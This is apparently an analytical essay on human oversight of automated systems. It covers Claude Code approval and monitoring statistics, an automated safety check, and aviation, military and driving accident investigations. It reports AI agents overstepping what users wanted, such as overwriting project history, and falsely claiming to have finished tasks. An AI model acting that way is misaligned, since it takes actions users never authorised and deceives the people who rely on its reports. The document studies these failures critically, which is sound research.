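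The most obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. This seems more likely than a loss of skill, because three months is a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like, and the airline pilots in Casner's experiment had kept much of their handling skill despite years of automation. Less careful searching might also be easier to reverse than lost skill.

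But the study had no comparison centres that carried on without AI, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. The doctors may also have been busier, since the records include 795 examinations from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from after. AI assistance normally raises detection, yet the assisted rate (third row of the table) was lower than the unassisted rate before AI arrived. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it would also be expected if patients in the later period had fewer adenomas or doctors had less time.

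How widely the result applies depends more on the number of doctors (19) than on the number of unassisted examinations (1,443), because a few doctors who changed their habits could move the average a lot. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and later withdraw it for a while. Testing the same doctors on recorded examinations would help distinguish lost skill from less careful searching. The study is a serious warning about experienced professionals, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

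### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Companies that sell coding agents can observe far more people than any of these studies included. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Experienced users let the agent run without permission prompts (full auto-approval) in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, where a turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

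People who approve less carefully also interrupt more. A user who has switched off approval prompts can't stop a bad action by refusing it, so they have to interrupt. Experienced users may have moved from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. They may also have learned to recognise a bad approach early. Anthropic favours this kind of explanation, and it fits Sheridan's description of a supervisor who monitors and intervenes.

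Another possible explanation is that experienced users interrupt more turns simply because their turns are longer, without watching any more closely. If a user has a 0.5% chance of interrupting after any given action, she will interrupt about 5% of turns that contain ten actions and about 9% of turns that contain 18. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing interruptions per action or per minute.

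A later study makes longer turns a plausible explanation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical prompt from someone who appeared to be an expert in the task set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Expertise in a task probably overlaps with experience using Claude Code, though the two aren't the same.

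Both figures might also change because the groups contain different people. Users who dislike supervising an agent may give up after a few sessions, so those with hundreds of sessions are partly the people it suited from the start. It is also impossible to tell from an average whether the people who switched off prompts were the ones who interrupted more.

On the most complex tasks in the February study, Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Answering the agent's questions takes much less attention than watching it constantly. But the questions help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, so they offer little protection against confident mistakes.

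### Why 97% approval doesn't prove inattention

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and rejecting 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but careful users might also produce it. If 3% of prompts are for unwanted actions, a user who judges every prompt correctly will approve 97%, and so will someone who reads nothing and clicks "no" at random 3% of the time.

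The fact that people reject plans doesn't show that they examine them more closely, either. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it because she objects to one. If each plan has 16 decisions and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each decision, she will reject about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Real decisions aren't independent, but the same level of scrutiny could in principle produce both figures.

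The approval rate seems to have risen from 93%, the figure in Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Tired users could be one reason, but a better agent would also get more approvals. An automated check described in the article blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, so even a reviewer that examines every action may approve nearly everything. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

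Users' settings show more clearly that many people want fewer prompts. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without asking. For 43% of users, the rule covered something as broad as every Python command, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Some of these users presumably knew that. Others may have mistakenly believed that they were still reviewing anything dangerous.

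### Counting the harm that gets through

Anthropic also tried to compare outcomes under manual approval and auto mode, which uses an automated check. Its researchers had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

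This supports the case for the automated check, but less strongly than it appears to, because the comparison covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful, and the safety system flagged all ten in both. If it flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions overall, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, even though the modes were equally dangerous. Users also choose their mode, perhaps partly according to the task. A random sample of all sessions would avoid the first problem but not the second.

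Known failures are scarce even inside Anthropic. To test the check on real cases, the company collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and which the employee had refused or someone had later flagged. The check let through about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a code change doesn't necessarily authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

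Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The 52 cases don't show how often people catch such actions, because the collection could only include cases that the employee or someone else noticed.

### Who steers the agent, and how well

The study of 400,000 sessions also describes how people divide the work with an agent. A model read each session, listed the important decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. This division is close to the proposal that people keep the larger decisions and leave single actions to machines.

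Users who do the planning themselves may still be unable to rescue a failing session. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices also abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Expertise here means knowledge of the task rather than programming skill, so an accountant who knows which rules a script must follow could count as an expert.

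These figures fit Bainbridge's argument that an effective supervisor has to know the work. But the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one of its signals of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks and values, which accounts for some differences between users but doesn't remove this possible bias. Its researchers also couldn't see whether people went on to use the code.

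### Six agent hours per employee hour

Anthropic's staff supervise agents more intensively than most people do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that in August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a figure of 19 hours for the research organisation. According to the summary, the researchers counted only sessions that employees started themselves, included the hours of any subagents (agents that another agent starts), and assumed a 40-hour week for each employee.

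A ratio of six agent hours per employee hour measures how much the agents ran, whereas fan-out is meant to estimate how many agents a person can keep working. The ratio does not show that each person can supervise six agents properly, because one agent may direct several of the others and some may run while the employee is asleep.

In interactive sessions, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports the figure this way in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, but in the description attached to this Fortune article, the 80% is a share of delays, which could still be a small part of a session.

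Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. The waiting shows that agents could do more if people answered sooner, but not why people took so long. If an agent works for five minutes and its user replies 20 minutes later, it has waited 80% of the time, whether the user was struggling with nine other agents, having lunch or carefully reading its output. A company that tried to reduce the waiting could end up reducing review. An idle agent also costs much less than an idle employee, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

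The estimates of reading load are more worrying. Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9% of the output. She doesn't need to read it all, because much of it is intermediate work that she can ignore if the result is right. But the 9% estimate assumes she reads 250 words a minute, which is a speed for ordinary prose, and checking unfamiliar code takes longer. Engineers must therefore rely on samples, tests, summaries or other agents, and the experiments on hidden defects give reason to worry about how well they do this.

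Agents also make it hard to decide what to read first. One engineer complained that they ask for trivial help as urgently as they ask for help with a serious problem, like a child who wants a juice box opened while another child is bleeding. Hochstein connects this to Klein and colleagues' argument that an agent needs some idea of what its human partners are doing. It also prevents the scheduling Carbonell described, in which the observer attends first to whatever poses the greatest risk, because the observer has to open every request to find out how urgent it is.

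### Managing agents as a job

Some employees have started building agents to handle requests from other agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which also includes writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, and building displays to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions, and its share was highest in infrastructure, at 29%.

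The 22% is a share of sessions, which vary in length, because the researchers had a model classify a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, instead describes it as a share of employees' time. The figure also leaves out most ordinary supervision, such as reading the result of a task and asking for a correction. The time employees spend supervising agents could therefore be well above or below 22%. The rise in the figure is more informative than its level, provided the model classified old and new sessions the same way.

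Engineers also saved about five times as many code changes per person as in December 2025. More changes don't necessarily mean more useful work, and Anthropic tripled in size within a year. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of agents by comparing 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who had not, but the engineers chose when to adopt them.

The comparison of code quality is more careful because it matched code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The researchers found no difference in how often people later deleted or reversed the two kinds of code. This is encouraging evidence that the supervised agents' code wasn't obviously worse. But people have to notice a defect before they can remove it, and they could miss more defects in agents' code if they understand it less well, as the students in Balepur's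 experiment did.

The share of junior people among new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%. Managers increasingly looked for judgement and the ability to work independently. Hochstein worries that if companies stop hiring juniors, there will eventually be no experienced engineers. Bainbridge had the same worry about plants whose first supervisors were former manual operators. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic also found that people turned first to Claude with questions they used to ask their colleagues, and one engineer said that junior colleagues came to them less often. Neither study measures whether junior employees are learning less.

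Anthropic sells the agents and was expected to list on the stock market soon after the staff study appeared. Outside researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned its motives and framing. The company published only aggregate figures, so nobody else can check the analysis. Large gains in output help it sell agents, but the findings that agents wait most of the time and write more than anyone can read are less obviously good for sales, unless the remedy is more automation.

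### How supervisors describe the work

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents, and 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload. But 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 58% said the same of keeping track of changes. Half the developers both reported a lower workload and rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

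These answers are compatible if the agent does many easy tasks and leaves the developer a few hard ones, as Bainbridge would have expected. The answers also show why a single question about workload is a poor way to judge whether supervision is manageable.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 52.3% of respondents said they checked the result once the agent had finished, 30.8% reviewed changes step by step, and 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some respondents evidently used more than one approach. About 70% paid more attention when the work was important or risky, and 31.8% paid less after the agent had performed reliably several times. Both adjustments are sensible in principle, but several good results are weak evidence of a low failure rate, because an agent that fails on one task in ten, on average, still has a 59% chance of completing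 five in a row.

In the survey, 25.2% of respondents said that their attention to permission prompts was limited or had declined. That seems low compared with the results of Anthropic's experiment, but people may not notice that they have stopped reading the prompts, or may not want to admit it. The respondents and the tools also differed, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other.

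### Complaints about babysitting

People who post about agents online are often much less satisfied than survey respondents. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. One user complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the job alone. The contrast with the 83% of developers who reported less work may reflect who was sampled, since neither source used a random sample of users. Frustrated people have more reason to post, while people who found agents useless may have stopped using them and so be missing from surveys of current users.

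A language model identified 4,367 of the posts (2.7%) as describing a failure in how an agent carried out a task, such as exceeding its instructions or falsely claiming to have finished. This share isn't a failure rate, because many posts weren't about a particular task, one post could describe several failures, and Mittal and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable enough. The model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample. The researchers used the posts to find out what kinds of failure exist, and sorted the failures into 23 categories.

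They then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users of agents, partly because people remembered few kinds of failure unprompted. One of the most commonly experienced failures was an agent that kept running without making progress. Users waiting for such an agent had the opposite problem from Anthropic's employees, who kept their agents waiting. A measure of how long an agent has been running would count both useful work and this kind of failure as activity.

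Participants thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. People who had not experienced a failure rated it as less noticeable than did those who had. Experience may teach users what to look for, or users who missed a failure may have reported that it never happened to them, leaving mainly those who noticed it in the experienced group.

That possibility affects any ranking of failures by how often users report them. Fewer participants reported an agent exposing sensitive information than any other failure. Such leaks may well be rare, but they can also happen without any sign visible to the user, whereas an agent that runs for an hour without finishing is hard to overlook. To estimate how often such failures happen, researchers would have to audit a random sample of completed tasks, including those the user considered successful.

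## Accident investigations

Accident investigators work backwards from a visible failure, often with recordings accurate to a fraction of a second. They can therefore establish when a supervisor could have noticed a problem and when she acted, which most field records don't show. They can also distinguish four causes that look alike from outside. The supervisor may not have been paying attention, may have misunderstood the machine, or may have had no way to check or change what it was doing. Her employer or the designers may also have given her a job she was unlikely to do well.

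### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft then stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The remedy is to lower the nose. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, gives this sequence:

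| Time after disconnection | What the aircraft did and showed | What the pilots did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | An alarm sounds as the autopilot disconnects, and the displayed speed collapses | One co-pilot takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly | The other co-pilot asks what it is |
| 11 seconds | Failure messages appear, but none says that the speeds disagree | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds, and starts reading the messages |
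| 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again, and the aircraft is near 37,000 feet | Told to descend, the pilot flying lowers the nose, but not enough |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds | The pilot flying adds full thrust and raises the nose |
| 97 seconds | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning stops | The captain returns |

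The pilot took the controls almost at once, well under the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds in driving studies, but the problem was what he did next. The BEA considers his first sharp pull understandable as a startled reaction. It gives five possible reasons why he kept pulling, but cannot choose between them.

Calling this inattention would be misleading, because an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning and both men were working hard on other parts of the problem. The pilot flying probably also misunderstood the situation. He may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since the failure messages gave a maximum speed and no minimum. His training had linked the shaking he could feel with excessive speed as well as with a stall, although on an A330 it happens only near a stall. He may also have believed the aircraft couldn't stall, but that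 was no longer true after the computers switched off some of their protections.

The design of the stall warning made the pilot's confusion worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the wing-angle readings as invalid and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the readings valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he appears to have reacted by raising the nose, which silenced it.

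The pilots had the means to recover, at least in the first minute, because the aircraft responded to their inputs throughout. But no display showed the angle of the wings to the air, and neither pilot could easily see how the other was moving his control stick. The airline had never trained the two co-pilots to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there. Their simulator exercise on unreliable speed readings had none of the failure messages that filled the screen that night.

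### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on the approach, and the pilot flying tried to descend faster by selecting a different autopilot mode. That mode makes the aircraft climb or descend to the altitude set on the control panel. He had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb.

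He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed, into a mode called "hold", in which it leaves the throttles alone. Albright, a pilot whose website reproduces long passages of the full NTSB report, gives the times:

| Seconds before impact | What the aircraft did and showed | What the pilots did |
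|---|---|---|
| 84 | The new mode starts a climb | The pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and pulls the throttles to idle |
| 77 | "HOLD" appears on both main displays | Nobody notices |
| 35 | At 500 feet the speed is right, but the engines are idling and the descent is too fast | They continue, although the airline's rules require them to abandon the landing |
| 27 | The speed falls below the minimum for the approach | Nobody comments |
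| 18 | At 200 feet the speed is about 120 knots | The instructor notices that it is low |
| 11 | A caution alert sounds at 114 knots | Nobody adds power |
| 7 | The speed is still falling | The instructor calls "speed" and pushes the throttles forward |

The alert came at about the last moment when the crew could have climbed away. That moment was 24 seconds after they reached 500 feet but only seven seconds after the instructor noticed the low speed, and he took about 11 seconds to respond.

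Here a wrong mental model seems to have caused the failure of attention. The pilot flying told investigators that the autothrottle always maintained the selected speed while it was on. A pilot who believes that has little reason to keep checking the speed, particularly while busy trying to lose height. The pilot flying had only 43 hours on the 777 (UPI, *NTSB*, 2013), but more experienced colleagues were unsure too. An instructor at the airline learned only after the accident that "hold" gave no protection against low speed. The airline's chief 777 pilot told investigators, in a passage Albright reproduces, that this was in the operating manual but not in the training curriculum.

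The crew had working throttles all along. They even came close to correcting the autothrottle mode by accident. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, describes an informal habit among Asiana pilots of switching off both flight directors (steering guides on the displays) and then turning one back on. With the autopilot disconnected, that would have made the autothrottle control speed again. But the instructor never switched off his own flight director, and Boeing's pilot manuals didn't mention the effect.

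Asiana and Boeing both contributed to the crash. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. Outside a simulator, the pilot flying had never made a visual approach without an electronic signal for the descent path. The instructor was on his first flight in that role and hadn't supervised a trainee during his own instructor training. The NTSB also blames inadequate descriptions of the system in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training.

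In 2009 another autothrottle cut the power too early on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam, because the left of the plane's two height sensors was faulty. Dekker (2023) points out that the pilots' manuals and training implied that using the right-hand autopilot would protect them from such a fault. In fact the autothrottle always used the left sensor, so a pilot who had learned everything available would still have misunderstood the system.

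### The Patriot shootings

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its two crew. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) attributes the Patriots' friendly-fire engagements in the war to misclassified radar tracks. It adds that Patriots in fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring, had successfully engaged ballistic missiles.

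The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado in 2004. In outline:

1. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met very broad criteria.
2. The system sent an electronic identification request and received no reply.
3. The operators saw what appeared to be a missile heading for them.
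4. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

Nothing in this account suggests that the battery's crew weren't paying attention. They could have declined to fire, but they had few means of checking the classification. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited contact with units that had a wider view. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and much less on false alarms.

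They also needed to know how often such an alarm would be false. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the war had involved nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the system had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have shown 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so about four in five "missiles" on the screen would have been friendly aircraft. The Board found that operators had instead learned to trust the software. That trust makes some sense under heavy missile attack, when a minute's doubt could be fatal, but much less when the sky is full of friendly aircraft.

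The F/A-18 case also seems to have involved a misunderstood mode. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, making them ready caused them to fire. Hawley and colleagues concede that the air defence community poorly understood what supervising such a system involved and how to prepare people for it. This is an organisational failure, and more alert operators could have done little about it.

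### The Uber test car in Tempe

The clearest case of failed attention is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at night when it killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A lone operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) compares the car's data with video of the operator:

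| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, where an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in view | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 1.5 | Keeps reclassifying the pedestrian, discarding her earlier positions each time | Still looking down |
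| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, and suppresses braking for one second without an alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Begins to steer 0.02 seconds before impact |

The operator didn't brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She wouldn't have had to stop completely in that time to avoid a collision. Volvo simulated how the car's original emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. Braking from 1.4 seconds before impact avoided a collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to get clear. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's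 performance somewhat.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. At 45 mph, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time. No reasonable standard for how often to check the road would allow this, so "complacency" is easier to justify here than in most experiments. But the case doesn't show that an operator who was trying to watch would have failed, because she had brought the distraction with her.

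Still, the job made inattention easy. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Supervisors had video from inside the cars but rarely looked at it. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid interference between the two systems' radars. Uber's own software would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, so the company was relying on the operator when she had the least time to react.

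The operator had working brakes and steering, but for one second the car neither braked nor warned her. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for most people to react. Reviewing video from earlier trips could have revealed the operator's inattention weeks before the crash. Afterward, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

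### A wider review of driver-assistance crashes

An investigation of one crash can't show whether its pattern is common. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19.

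Those drivers had more time than the operator in Tempe, so slow reactions seem unlikely to explain many of the 59 crashes. The regulator also blamed Autopilot's design, which it said did too little to keep drivers engaged given how much the system allowed them to do. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the alerts, but the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. Like the investigations of single crashes, the review omits drivers who looked up in time.

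### Hindsight and missing successes

Someone who knows how an accident ended can pick out the cues that mattered, which the people involved had to find among many others. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people told the outcome of a historical event considered that outcome more likely and thought they would have foreseen it. Knowing the outcome also affects judgements of conduct. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, 112 anaesthetists reviewed cases in which the care was identical but the patient's injury was either temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

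Timelines like those above encourage the same mistake because they leave out most of what the supervisor was seeing and hearing. Recordings and simulations help investigators correct for it. In simulations of the Asiana approach, test pilots who started five miles from the runway, as high and fast as the real crew, could not stabilize the approach without exceeding the airline's descent-rate limits. This result is better evidence that the earlier errors mattered than anyone's opinion of how a good pilot would have flown.

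Selection by outcome is harder to correct. The Asiana crew should have abandoned the landing at 500 feet, but so should many others. According to the passages that Albright reproduces, crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to landing. Nearly all of these end safely, so continuing can't by itself explain this accident. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that Boeing used a similar argument to defend its design, pointing to more than 55 million safe landings with the same automatic flight system. But the problem would never have arisen in most of those landings. It would be more useful to know how often crews let the speed fall with the autothrottle in "hold", and how often they caught it.

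The BEA examined earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise. None of those crews carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed, and nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Their aircraft stayed close to their intended paths, which the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities took as a sign that the risk was under control. These safe outcomes had hidden how poorly the official procedure worked. The Air France crew made some of the same mistakes as crews who landed safely, and differed mainly in its prolonged climb.

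On 7 October 2008, less than eight months before the Air France accident, a Qantas crew saved an aircraft of the same type. Qantas 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when a faulty unit began sending bursts of false data to the flight computers. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain flew by hand amid false warnings of both a stall and excessive speed. About two minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down so sharply that people hit the cabin ceiling. The captain pulled back and recovered the lost height, but within three minutes the aircraft dived again, less steeply.

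The pilots didn't know the cause and couldn't be sure they had stopped it. They kept flying by hand, diverted to the airfield at Learmonth and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive. More than 100 people were injured, but everyone survived. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, published in 2011, praised the crew's judgement.

Both crews heard a stall warning and didn't act on it. The Qantas crew was right, because its warning was false. Its pilots could also see in clear daylight that the aircraft was flying level, while the Air France crew was in cloud at night. An investigator might conclude from the Air France accident alone that pilots should always obey the warning, and from Qantas 72 alone the opposite.

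Investigators examined Qantas 72 so closely because people were hurt, which makes it a selected case. A pilot who notices "hold" on the display and adds power a few seconds later may never tell anyone. Flight recorders would capture many such recoveries, and airlines could search the recordings for every flight with the same failure, whatever the outcome.
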